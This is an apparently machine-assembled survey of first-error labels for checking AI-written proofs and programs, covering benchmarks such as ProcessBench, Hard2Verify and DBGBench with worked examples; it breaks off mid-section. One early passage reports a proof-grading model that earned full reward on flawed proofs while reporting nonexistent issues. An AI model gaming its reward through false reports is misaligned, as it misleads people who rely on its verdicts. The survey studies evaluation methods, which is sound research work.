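# Step-level error labels for proofs and programs

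## What a first-error label is and what a correct answer leaves unchecked

Large language models solve math and programming problems by writing out their steps, and anyone who wants to rely on the result needs a way to check those steps. One tool for this is the first-error label, a number that gives the position of the earliest wrong step in a solution, or −1 if every step is sound. Researchers collect these labels from people who know the subject, give the same solutions to an AI model, and count how often the model's answers match the labels.

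Researchers use this test on two types of model. A critic reports errors in a solution. In most studies it is a general language model instructed to go through the text step by step. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers use the scores to choose between solutions to the same problem or as a reward when training another model. An outcome reward model, by contrast, learns only from whether the final result was right. A simple threshold can turn step scores into a predicted first error. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) counts the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error and a solution with no such step as sound.

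A verdict on the whole solution is simpler to ask for, but a critic can get it right while objecting to a sound step and missing the faulty one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in a model they trained to grade proofs. When the reward depended only on the grade, the model could earn full reward on a flawed proof while reporting issues that did not exist. A critic is less likely to get credit this way on a benchmark that records where the error is.

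### The task in ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the task the form that most later work follows. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four public test sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both largely olympiad-level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, with no errors planted. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labeled them, using a procedure that discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement.

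The input is a problem *P* and a solution *S* = {*s*₀, …, *s*ₙ₋₁}. The output is an index *i* in {−1, 0, …, *n*−1}, where −1 means all steps are correct and any other value means the earliest error occurs at step *sᵢ*. Counting starts at 0, so a label of 2 refers to the third step.

A step is one numbered unit of the written solution and the smallest unit a label can point to, so it matters how the text is divided. Some models start a new paragraph after every line, while others put several inferences in one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed the original line breaks and had a language model insert new ones, so that each paragraph would contain a logically complete part of the argument. Even so, a step may contain more than one inference, and the label does not show which one failed.

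Zheng and colleagues list four kinds of error that make a step wrong:

- mathematical errors: incorrect calculations, algebraic manipulations or uses of a formula;
- logical errors: invalid deductions, unwarranted assumptions or flawed reasoning;
- conceptual errors: misunderstanding or misapplying a concept or the problem itself;
- completeness errors: leaving out a condition, constraint or justification that the solution needs in order to be valid.

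Annotators could also use their own judgement to mark errors that were not on the list, and they did not have to record the type of error.

One item from the benchmark shows how this works. The problem asks for the integer *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model wrote five steps:

| Step | What the solution claims | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360° | Correct |
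| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208° | Correct |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | Wrong |
| 3 | cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | Valid in itself |
| 4 | *n* = 28 | Rests on step 2 |

The label is 2 because the identity in that step lacks a minus sign; cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. A critic in the study confirmed the error by trying θ = 30°, which makes the two sides √3/2 and −√3/2. The right answer is 152, because cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°).

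Step 3 illustrates why the label stops at the first error. It uses the evenness of cosine correctly, but on a quantity that should never have appeared. Zheng and colleagues regard the correctness of such a step as ambiguous. They give the example of a solution that computes *x* = 2 where *x* should be 3 and then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. Two careful annotators could disagree about every line after that point without either having misread anything, whereas the first wrong step is the same however they treat its consequences.

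### Right answers with wrong steps

In the cosine example the final answer is wrong as well, so a comparison with the answer key would have raised the alarm. Often it would not. Zheng and colleagues deliberately took equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers from each test set, and the annotators then found errors in many of the solutions whose answer was right:

| Test set | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
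|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

On grade-school problems a right answer is good evidence of sound working. On Omni-MATH it leaves the odds slightly worse than even.

When a model reaches a right answer through bad reasoning, the cause is usually mundane. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for all functions satisfying *f*(*x*² − *y*²) = *x f*(*x*) − *y f*(*y*). A model tries some simple forms, notices that *f*(*x*) = *kx* works, and offers that as the solution. The answer is right, but the model gives no argument that no other function qualifies, which is the hard part of the problem. In other cases two errors cancel, or the model recalls the answer from its training data.

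If ProcessBench used final answers instead of first-error labels, it would count 521 flawed solutions as error-free, nearly a quarter of all the flawed ones, and a critic that correctly objected to any of them would lose marks. The final answers would show that the remaining flawed solutions contained an error, but not where. The same weakness affects training. Math-Shepherd, a well-known process reward model, was trained on automatic labels that rate a step by how often solutions continued from it reach the right answer. Zheng and colleagues point out that such labels lose much of their value when flawed steps frequently lead to right answers.

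The exact percentages call for some caution because they describe open models from 2024 or earlier and include completeness errors, so a solution with a correctly guessed answer and too little justification counts as flawed. Zheng and colleagues also concede that some labels may be inaccurate, especially on the olympiad-level problems where the shares are highest. The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages, since the share rose with problem difficulty for every model they examined.

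Other studies differ widely on the size of the gap. Mahdavi and colleagues had former olympiad medallists and researchers grade five models on problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share that were fully correct was zero for three of the models and at most 14.3% for the other two. Somewhat newer models did much better on the contest problems in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar scores there on answers alone, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

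*IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, reports a correlation of 0.51 between scores on short-answer subquestions and human grades for the full proofs, and calls the final answer a useful proxy for a model's ability. That seems fair for comparing models over many problems, but a label has to be right about one particular solution, which is harder.

Newer models still reach right answers through false steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step, even under a narrower definition that does not count an omitted proof as an error. Eight models then critiqued the solutions, with and without the certified answer in view. When the critics saw the answer, the share of wrong-answer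 solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. They showed no sign of improvement on the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, where the estimated change was −8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3.

In a follow-up experiment, Yeadon and colleagues took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the critics that each solution's answer was the certified one. The reasoning was the same, but the flagging rate was 66 points lower than when the critics were given the true answer. This suggests that the critics were largely comparing final answers. The finding about the set of 24 is less secure than this result, because the set is small and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them.

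### Where the labels came from

The practice began as a way to train models. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a "major mistake". They defined this as a step that states something incorrect or that would have to be undone to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This turned 1,560 marked solutions into 9,856 step labels for an early process reward model. The team also measured how often right answers came with wrong reasoning. They argued that these hidden errors are the ones to worry about, because anyone can filter out wrong answers.

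*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea at a much larger scale with OpenAI's PRM800K, a dataset of some 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. In the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. This reduced labelling costs and allowed a cleaner comparison with outcome supervision, because both methods reveal that a flawed solution contains a mistake and the step labels add only its location. PRM800K was of little use as a test because most of its flawed solutions break off at the first error. Zheng and colleagues counted just 90 complete flawed solutions in its test data.

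Error labels went from training data to a benchmark with BIG-Bench Mistake, which Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues introduced in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). It contains 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five tasks, most of them outside mathematics, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Each solution is labeled with the location of its first logical error. The tasks were simple enough that annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly, but models of the time struggled to find the errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models have since scored well above the GPT-4 baseline.

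Tyen and colleagues recorded whether the answer was correct separately from whether the reasoning was, and the two records disagree in both directions. In logical deduction, 294 of 300 solutions contained a mistake but 45 had the right answer, so at least 39 solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In multistep arithmetic, 255 solutions had a wrong answer but only 238 had a marked mistake, so at least 17 wrong answers had no marked mistake. An annotator may have missed a mistake, or the strict text match used to grade answers may have rejected a correct answer because of its formatting. Either way, these solutions are worth rechecking.

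### When there is no final answer

Lightman and colleagues expected easy-to-check answers to become rarer in more complex domains. Proofs are the clearest case because the question already states the conclusion. Every attempt ends with that statement, so a grader who checked only the last line would pass them all.

A program has no such line either. It has to behave correctly on every permitted input, and tests cover only some of them. A failed test, if the test itself is right, shows that the code has an error but not where it is. A program that passes may still fail on an untested input.

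Finding the first error is much the same task for proofs. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to olympiad and university proofs. The input is a problem and a proof in *n* steps, and the output is either "correct" or the index of the first erroneous step. Final answers helped in building ProcessBench, but that help is not available for proofs.

Zheng and colleagues used the reference answers first to sort solutions before any expert had read them. They compared final answers automatically and drew equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, which guaranteed a good supply of flawed ones. With proofs, nobody knows the mix until someone has graded them. Dekoninck and colleagues wanted a roughly even split, so they had to adjust their selection as their judges' verdicts came in, and they added problems from international competitions when models turned out to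 be passing about 65% of the national ones. Of the final 5,062 proofs, 43% were correct. This method works, but it uses expert time to find out what Zheng and colleagues could learn from the answer key with almost no effort.

Second, Zheng and colleagues used the final answer to check the finished labels. They discarded any solution that the annotators had judged sound but whose answer was wrong. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on the olympiad-level problems. But the annotators had the reference answers, so they could see that a solution with a wrong answer had to contain an error, and they were unlikely to call it sound. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of how often experts overlook an error when nothing alerts them to it.

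The check was also narrow, because it could only expose a false −1 on a solution with a wrong answer. It could not confirm that an error was at step 4 rather than step 6, and it did not help with solutions whose answers were right. Proofs don't get even this check, so a mistaken −1 stays in the benchmark until another reader or a formal check finds the error.

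## Deciding what counts as the first error in a proof

A proof has no final answer that could reveal a mistaken label, so the quality of the label depends on the rules the annotators follow. Three recent benchmarks all ask experts to find errors in numbered proofs written by language models, but their rules differ enough that the same proof can get a different label in each.

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of them open-ended. Experts marked every step as correct or incorrect. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level and asked experts to separate errors that invalidate a proof from those that a small repair would fix. For FaithSieve, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 550 proofs, 350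 on olympiad problems and 200 on university problems, and asked for the earliest step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable.

The differences are easier to see in a short flawed proof that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every integer *n* ≥ 1.

| Step | Text of the proof |
|---|---|
| 0 | *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1). |
| 1 | Exactly one of these three factors is even. |
| 2 | So the product is even. |
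| 3 | If *n* = 3*k*, then 3 divides *n*. If *n* = 3*k* + 1, then 3 divides *n* − 1. |
| 4 | So 3 also divides the product, and therefore 6 divides *n*³ − *n*. |

The claim is true, but the proof has two flaws. Step 1 is false for odd *n*. For example, when *n* = 3, the factors are 2, 3 and 4, and two of them are even. Step 2 needs only "at least one", which would be true. Step 3 leaves out the case *n* = 3*k* + 2, where 3 divides *n* + 1.

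### Cutting the proof into steps

For ProcessBench, a language model divided the finished solutions into steps. Pandit et al. and Kong et al. instead prompted the models writing the proofs to mark their own steps. This leaves the original text unchanged, but the size of each step then depends on the model that wrote the proof. Pandit et al. had to discard some responses that consisted of a few long, dense steps.

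Longer steps tend to make it easier for annotators to agree on the first error, but their labels then locate it less precisely. If steps 3 and 4 of the example were a single step, annotators would have only one place to mark the missing case and would probably agree on it.

Wang and colleagues argue that steps are convenient for annotators but often too large for checking the reasoning, because one step may contain a substitution, a new fact and a change of goal. Their system therefore splits each proof into smaller units, about 16 on average for the olympiad problems. Using GPT-5.4, it gave exactly the right label for 81.4% of these proofs, compared with 60.9% without the smaller units.

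A model that divides a proof into steps might silently correct the labeled error, so Wang and colleagues told theirs not to correct anything. Two experts then audited 50 of the divided proofs and concluded that 43 preserved the original first error. Anyone who re-divides a proof after experts have labeled it should therefore check that the labels still fit.

A smaller problem is that datasets number steps differently. Hard2Verify and AdvancedMathBench count steps from 0, as ProcessBench does. Wang and colleagues count from 1 and, when they score answers, use 0 for a correct proof. A 0 can therefore mean either that the first step is wrong or that the proof is correct, depending on the dataset.

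### True claims without enough justification

A step can state something true without giving an adequate reason for it. There is a good argument for calling this an error, because the reasons are all that a proof adds to the problem. But every written proof leaves something out, and if annotators counted every omission as an error, they would label hardly any proof sound.

Pandit and colleagues use a fairly strict standard in which a step must follow from earlier correct steps, and an unfounded leap makes it incorrect. When a step cites a theorem or an earlier result, annotators must check that the assumptions hold and that the proof describes and applies the result correctly. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, give an example of a proof that misstates an earlier result when reusing it. One lemma in an olympiad proof established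 that a set cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second.

Pandit and colleagues are more generous about hand-waving. Suppose a proof works through one case and then states that the second follows by a similar argument. The annotator must check whether the argument carries over, and can accept the step if it does. The label then records whether someone could do the omitted work, even though the proof's author did not.

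*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) similarly tells critics to flag a step if the proof breaks when that step is in doubt and a competent reader could not fill in the missing justification using only standard methods. The test is useful, but it depends on the words "competent" and "standard", which mean different things for a school olympiad and a doctoral exam. Telling the proof's author in advance how much to prove can reduce this problem. Kong and colleagues, for instance, told their models they could cite a theorem if it was famous enough to have something like a Wikipedia page.

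The critic in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) sorts the problems it finds in a proof into critical errors and justification gaps. Critical errors are false statements and logical fallacies, while justification gaps are places where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. When the critic finds a gap, it assumes the claim and checks whether the rest of the proof holds. *QED-Nano* (2026) uses almost the same instructions. Huang and Yang concede that minor gaps may not be well defined, since a minor gap can sometimes be seen as a concise argument.

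These groups do not indicate how serious a problem is. Step 1 of the example is false, so it looks like a critical error, but it does little harm to the proof. Yet a missing justification can make a proof fail.

Barkallah and colleagues make strictness adjustable. One model checks the parts of a proof and reports every objection, and another decides which objections count, based on a written description of how strict to be. An author about to submit a paper may want to hear about typos that other users would rather ignore. This works well for a tool, but benchmark makers have to choose one setting before labeling starts.

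Results from Kong and colleagues suggest that the choice of how much justification to require affects many verdicts. GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, rejected 95 proofs that the experts had accepted. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, often about intermediate steps that mathematicians usually omit. It also accepted 112 proofs in which the experts had found errors. The most common flaw it missed was an unjustified leap, which occurred in 51 of these proofs. The published counts do not separate verdicts that are plain mistakes from those that might count as right under a different standard of justification.

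### Omitted cases

A missing case is hard to locate because the error is something the proof leaves out. Annotators could mark the step where the case analysis is incomplete, the step that draws a general conclusion from it, or the end of the proof.

Pandit and colleagues decide in advance where annotators should mark an omitted case. If the main argument omits a case, annotators mark the last step. If the derivation of an intermediate result omits one, they mark the step that states the result and any later step that depends on it. In the example, both instructions lead to step 4, where the proof first asserts that 3 divides the product. If step 3 had ended with "so 3 always divides the product", the mark would belong there instead, although the mathematics would be the same.

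A fixed rule lets annotators who notice the same omission record the same step number. Critics, however, do not get the rule. In their prompts, Pandit and colleagues tell critics to count errors inherited from earlier steps, but do not say where to report a missing case. If step 1 of the example were corrected, the missing case would be the only flaw. A critic could then notice that *n* = 3*k* + 2 was absent, name step 3, and lose the point because the label is 4.

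Kong and colleagues list a missing case as one form of incomplete argument but let the annotator decide which step to mark. Wang and colleagues define the first error as the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable, which could be either step 3 or step 4. One reason to choose step 4 is that every sentence in step 3 is true. But the list of cases is already incomplete in step 3, and an author would also make the repair there.

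### Errors carried forward

In the cosine example from ProcessBench, step 3 was valid in itself but depended on an earlier mistake. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls this an accumulation error, as opposed to a native error, which arises within the step.

Pandit and colleagues count both as incorrect, because a competition solution has to be correct throughout to receive full points. In step 2 of the divisibility proof, for example, the product is even for every *n*, but the step counts as incorrect because the proof infers this from a false claim. The experts marked 780 of the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify as incorrect, including both new and inherited errors.

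None of this changes which step is labeled as the first error, but it matters when researchers score every step or when a solution recovers from a mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) deals with long reasoning traces, in which models often go back and correct themselves. It counts a step that builds on an earlier mistake as incorrect, and a step that fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach as correct. A label that stopped at the first error would miss the recovery. This matters less for a finished proof, since readers expect the author to have removed abandoned attempts.

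Barkallah and colleagues judge each part of a proof separately. A language model first rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and records which modules rely on which. A model then checks each module, assuming that the ones it relies on are correct. A module should therefore fail only because of its own errors, and the recorded links show which other modules those errors affect. The weak point is the rewriting, which may not be faithful to the original, so they add an optional stage in which a model compares the two versions and corrects discrepancies.

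### Stopping at the first error or reading on

ProcessBench labels stop at the first error because the status of later steps is ambiguous. For the same reason, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) deletes everything after the first incorrect step.

Kong and colleagues argue that stopping there is a poor rule for proofs. In their view, proofs written by models often contain minor slips before the failure that matters. An annotator who stops at the first error may then record something trivial and never reach the flaw that invalidates the argument. They therefore ask experts to read the whole proof and sort its errors into two kinds:

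- A fatal error invalidates the overall chain of reasoning or prevents the proof from establishing its conclusion. Examples are proving only one direction of an equivalence and treating a necessary condition as sufficient.
- A recoverable error is a local problem that a minor correction or some added justification can fix without changing the main strategy. Examples are notation slips, small algebraic mistakes and small omitted justifications.

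Experts record the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, and a comment explaining the verdict. They do not have to list errors after the first fatal one, so the required list ends there rather than at the first error of any kind.

Kong and colleagues illustrate this with a proof that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. In step 5 the proof defines a vector pointing to the right of the curve but applies a formula meant for the vector pointing to the left. This is a recoverable error in a sign convention. The fatal error is in step 9, which concludes that the circle is the shortest because any shortest curve would have to be a circle. The proof has not shown that a shortest curve exists.

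The first-error label for this proof would be step 5. A critic that flagged only the sign convention would be scored as correct, while one that ignored the convention and found the fatal error would be scored as wrong. This is a strong objection to using first-error labels for proofs. It is unclear how often the objection applies, because Kong and colleagues do not report how many of their proofs have a recoverable error before the fatal one.

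Their method is also more work for annotators. An expert can mark a step as wrong just by seeing that it is wrong, but to call the error recoverable, the expert has to find a repair and check that the rest of the proof works with it.

The distinction has little effect on the overall verdict, because Kong and colleagues count a proof as fully correct only if it has no errors of either kind. They write that recoverable errors do not necessarily invalidate a proof, but when they score critics, they count a proof as incorrect even if its only fault is a notation slip.

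Huang and Yang take a middle course by telling their critic to skip any step that relies on a critical error but to keep checking independent parts of the proof. For example, if a proof splits into cases and one contains an error, the critic should still check the others.

### The example under three sets of rules

None of the three teams labeled the divisibility proof, but their written instructions lead to the following results:

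| Rules | What the annotator records | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | Steps 1, 2 and 4 incorrect, steps 0 and 3 correct | First error at 1 |
| AdvancedMathBench, if the missing case is fatal | Recoverable error at 1, fatal error at 4 (or 3) | First fatal error at 4 (or 3) |
| AdvancedMathBench, if the missing case is recoverable | Recoverable errors at 1 and 4 (or 3) | No fatal error, but not fully correct |
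| FaithSieve, if only the slip in step 1 is recoverable | The missing case makes the proof unreliable | First error at 4 (or 3) |
| FaithSieve, if both flaws are recoverable | No material break in the proof | Correct |

The table keeps the numbering from 0, so FaithSieve's own labels would be one higher.

Hard2Verify gives the clearest answer. It instructs annotators to document every error "no matter how minor", so step 1, which is false, is the first error. The drawback is that the first-error label points to a word anyone could correct, when the more serious problem is elsewhere. The step-by-step labels do mark step 4 as incorrect, but they would do so even if the proof had covered all three cases, because step 4 also relies on step 2.

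Under the AdvancedMathBench rules, the slip in step 1 is clearly recoverable, since replacing "exactly" with "at least" fixes it. The missing case fits the definitions of both a fatal and a recoverable error. It is fatal because the proof covers only two of the three possible remainders, so it does not establish the claim for every *n*. It is also recoverable because adding one sentence, "if *n* = 3*k* + 2, then 3 divides *n* + 1", completes the proof without changing the strategy.

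Most mathematicians would find the repair obvious here, but few would call the error recoverable if the missing case were the hard part of the problem. The classification therefore depends on how difficult the repair looks to the annotator, and so partly on the annotator's skill. Kong and colleagues send uncertain cases for further discussion, which produces a single label, but a different group of experts could reasonably have chosen another.

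Wang and colleagues' annotators look for the earliest "material proof break". When they disagree, they examine how far later steps depend on the disputed claim, then decide together whether the step is recoverable or is the "first unrepaired error". But an error can be both recoverable and unrepaired. A reader can easily recover from the slip in step 1, for example, but the proof never repairs it. If the annotators took "unrepaired" literally, their label would match Hard2Verify's.

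For comparison with FaithSieve, Wang and colleagues also asked models to judge the proofs directly. They prompted these critics to report the first step with a wrong equation, an invalid deduction or an unjustified claim, with no exception for recoverable errors. A critic that followed the prompt would report step 1 of the example even if the experts had chosen a later step. GPT-5.4 reported errors in 33 of the 153 olympiad proofs that the experts had labeled correct. Some of these may be real but harmless slips that the experts let pass, though the published results do not show how many.

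FaithSieve's answer differed from the experts' label on 65 olympiad proofs. Most of these disagreements (43) were about which step contained the first error, not whether the proof was flawed. Here too, it is hard to know how many were mistakes by the system and how many were cases where the rules allow the first error to be placed at more than one step.

### Two disagreements in Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues describe two cases in which their annotators disagreed with a critic, the open model Seed-OSS-36B. Both involve problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists.

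The first is problem A6 from 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but proved it for only one input. The annotators objected that the equality held at a single point, so it was not an identity and the coefficients did not have to match. The polynomials *x* and *x*², for example, are equal at *x* = 1 but have different coefficients. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the generalization. The inference is invalid, which every set of rules above treats as an error, so the choice of rules hardly matters here. The only open question is whether a small repair could save the proof.

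The second, problem A1 from 2024, is less straightforward. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that if a number α is not an even integer, then α = *m* + β, where *m* is odd and β is at least 2/3 and less than 1. The annotators pointed out that this ignores the case where *m* is even and β lies between 0 and 1/3. For example, 2.1 is not an even integer, but it cannot be written in the form the proof requires. Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step as well.

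This omission is easier to locate than the one in the divisibility proof because Claude falsely claims that every remaining α has the stated form. Step 3 of the divisibility proof lists two true cases but doesn't say that they are the only ones.

The annotators also objected that the same step relied on Weyl's equidistribution theorem without stating explicitly which estimate it used or how it chose *n*. This objection depends much more than the first on the standard of justification. Under the test in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, a critic should let the omission pass if a competent reader could supply those details by standard methods. If the proof had not also missed a branch, the label for this step would have depended on that judgement alone.

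## Deciding what counts as the first error in a program

People read a proof from top to bottom, and each step depends on the ones above it, so annotators who disagree about a label still agree on what "first" means. Programs have no single order. A computer may run line 40 before line 10 and repeat a loop a thousand times. The model that wrote the code may also have written several pages of reasoning beforehand, or run commands and edited files along the way. "First error" can therefore mean at least four things.

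| Meaning | What the label points to | Critic it tests |
|---|---|---|
| First faulty line | The earliest line in the text that has to change | One that reviews finished code |
| First wrong value | The earliest moment in a run, on a particular input, when a variable or output is not what it should be | One that traces what the code does |
| First bad decision | The earliest step in the reasoning before the code that leads the solution astray | One that reads a model's plan or chain of thought, such as a process reward model |
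| First harmful action | The earliest action by a coding agent (a model that runs commands and edits files) that does damage or sets the task back | One that monitors an agent at work |

These are different skills, and a critic may recognise that a plan can't work but make a mistake tracing a loop. The four labels can also mark different places in the same program, even a very short one.

### A six-line example

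Suppose a function should return the largest sum of a nonempty contiguous block in a list of numbers. A model writes this:

```
0  best = 0
1  cur = 0
2  for x in numbers:
3      cur = max(0, cur + x)
4      best = max(best, cur)
5  return best
```

The variable `cur` is a running sum that resets to 0 whenever it would become negative, and `best` is the largest value of `cur` so far. For [2, −1, 3], the function correctly returns 4, the sum of the whole list. For [−3, −1], line 3 sets `cur` to 0 both times and the function returns 0, but no nonempty block has that sum. The right answer is −1, the sum of the block that contains only the second number.

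One repair is to start `best` at minus infinity on line 0 and change line 3 to `cur = max(x, cur + x)`, so that every block has at least one element. Both changes are necessary. If only line 0 changes, line 3 still turns −3 into 0 and `best` is set to 0. If only line 3 changes, `best` never falls below its starting value. With this repair, line 0 is the first faulty line.

Another repair leaves all six lines unchanged and adds a guard before line 5 that returns the largest number in the list if that number is negative. This is also correct, because when every number is negative, the best block is the largest number by itself, and otherwise the loop already finds the right sum. With this repair, the error is a missing case just before line 5. Like the missing case in the divisibility proof, it has no natural position, because the guard would work just as well above line 0.

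What counts as the first error depends on the task description as much as on the repair. If the description allowed empty blocks, whose sum is 0, 0 would be the right answer for [−3, −1] and the function would have no error.

A line number alone is an incomplete label for the first error in a program. The line an annotator marks depends on which repair they had in mind and how they read the specification, so anyone checking the label needs to know both.

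Looking for the first wrong value still requires someone to decide what each variable should contain. If `cur` should be the largest sum of a nonempty block ending at the current number, then on [−3, −1] it should be −3 after the first pass through line 3, and the 0 there is the first wrong value. If `cur` may also count the empty block, 0 is correct, and nothing goes wrong until line 5 returns it.

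Whether `cur` is ever wrong also depends on the input. On [2, −1, 3], it is right throughout under either reading. On [4, −5, 2], it is 0 after the second number but should be −1 under the nonempty reading. The function still returns the right answer, 4, just as a written solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step.

The first error may come before any code. If the model planned to start from zero "because the sum of no numbers is zero", that sentence is the first error, and the code implements it correctly. If the plan required at least one number and the model then wrote the same six lines, the plan is sound and the first error is in the code.

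### How far programmers agree on where a bug is

Locating a bug leaves much room for interpretation, but the best evidence on whether programmers agree is fairly encouraging, though it predates current language models. For *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues recruited eleven professional software engineers and one researcher to debug 27 real errors in find and grep, two widely used C programs with 17,000 and 19,000 lines of code. For each error, the participants received a short bug report and a failing test. They named the three to five regions of code needed to explain the cause, described how the error came about, and wrote a patch. The resulting dataset is called DBGBench.

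For most of the bugs, more than 75% of the participants independently named the same location. Typically, between half and two thirds named the second most common location, and between a third and a half named the third. On average, ten of the twelve participants gave essentially the same explanation of the bug, and those who gave a different explanation were less confident in it.

But the participants had an easier task than annotators who look for a first error. They knew there was a bug and had an input that triggered it, so they never had to decide whether a program was correct. Each could also name several regions, which made it more likely that most of them would share one, and they didn't have to say which region came first. A typical diagnosis refers to ten statements in three or four regions, often in different functions or files, and a first-error label would keep only one of them.

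A bug in `find` shows how hard it can be to decide which error comes first. The command `find -mtime -2` should list files less than two days old, but it listed files exactly two days old. The program calls the same function twice to interpret the minus sign. The first call also moves a pointer past the sign, so the second call gets only the number and takes it to mean "exactly 2". In the source file, the second call is on line 3038, the first call is on line 3109, and the pointer moves on line 3175. Someone reading the file from the top would reach the second call first, but someone tracing the run would stop at line 3175, where the pointer first ends up in the wrong place for that call.

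The patches don't show where the first error is either. Böhme and colleagues list four correct patches, none of which changes line 3175. Each either passes a copy of the pointer or moves it back after the first call.

In DBGBench, 18 of the 27 bugs had at least one correct fix that differed in concept from the original developer's. For a null pointer, for example, one programmer might allocate the missing memory and another might add a check. Researchers who test bug-finding tools often treat the lines the developer changed as the bug's true location, which is hard to defend given these results. Even a contractor who inserts a bug, and so knows which line changed, cannot rule out a good repair elsewhere.

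Asking annotators for a patch as well as a line would at least show which repair they had in mind, but someone would have to check the patch. Of the 290 patches in the experiment, 282 passed the failing test, but only 182 (63%) passed Böhme and colleagues' code review. Of the 108 that failed the review, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 fixed only part of the bug, and 19 removed the symptom but not the cause.

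In DBGBench, a bug can have more than one important location. *About DBGBENCH*, a page on the project's Saarland University website, defines a location as important if at least half of the participants reported it independently, and suggests scoring a tool on whether it finds at least one such location. For the largest-sum function, a label of this kind could include line 0, line 3 and the missing guard, and a critic that named any of them would get credit. This seems fairer than a single line number, provided that the number of lines a critic can name is limited. Otherwise, a critic could score well by listing most of the program.

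### Wrong ideas and wrong code

Some faulty programs have no line that can usefully be called the error, because the code correctly implements an approach that cannot work. Annotators can label the cause of these failures instead of their position.

In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), medallists from programming olympiads examined failed submissions to competition problems, 125 by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by human contestants with a similar rating. They recorded whether each failure came from the idea or from its implementation, with finer categories inside each group.

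The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm than the human contestants and 25 fewer in the logic of the implementation. All the initialization errors, such as a wrong starting value, were in human submissions. But 45 more of the model's submissions than the humans' failed even the sample inputs printed in the problem. The humans could run their code before submitting it and o3-mini could not, so a model with access to a terminal would probably catch many of these failures.

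If the pattern holds for newer models, a benchmark made of small mistakes in otherwise good code would test critics on the errors that models are least likely to make. The medallists formally labeled only the output of o3-mini, a model from early 2025, but Zheng and colleagues report that a preliminary look at other models suggested the same pattern.

Their published labels give the cause of each failure but not the line, so they could be used to test whether a critic understands why a program failed, but not whether it can locate the error. The cause can also be as debatable as the line. In the largest-sum function, one medallist might see an error in the idea, because the author forgot about lists of negative numbers. Another might see an error in the implementation, because `best` has the wrong starting value. Both explanations fit the same code, so we would need to know the author's plan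 to tell which is right.

In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) obtained the plans by asking models to write an editorial before any code. In competitive programming, an editorial is an explanation of the algorithm in ordinary language. The team tested 19 models on 83 contest problems in three ways: without an editorial, with the model's own editorial, and with one written by the problem's setter or tester.

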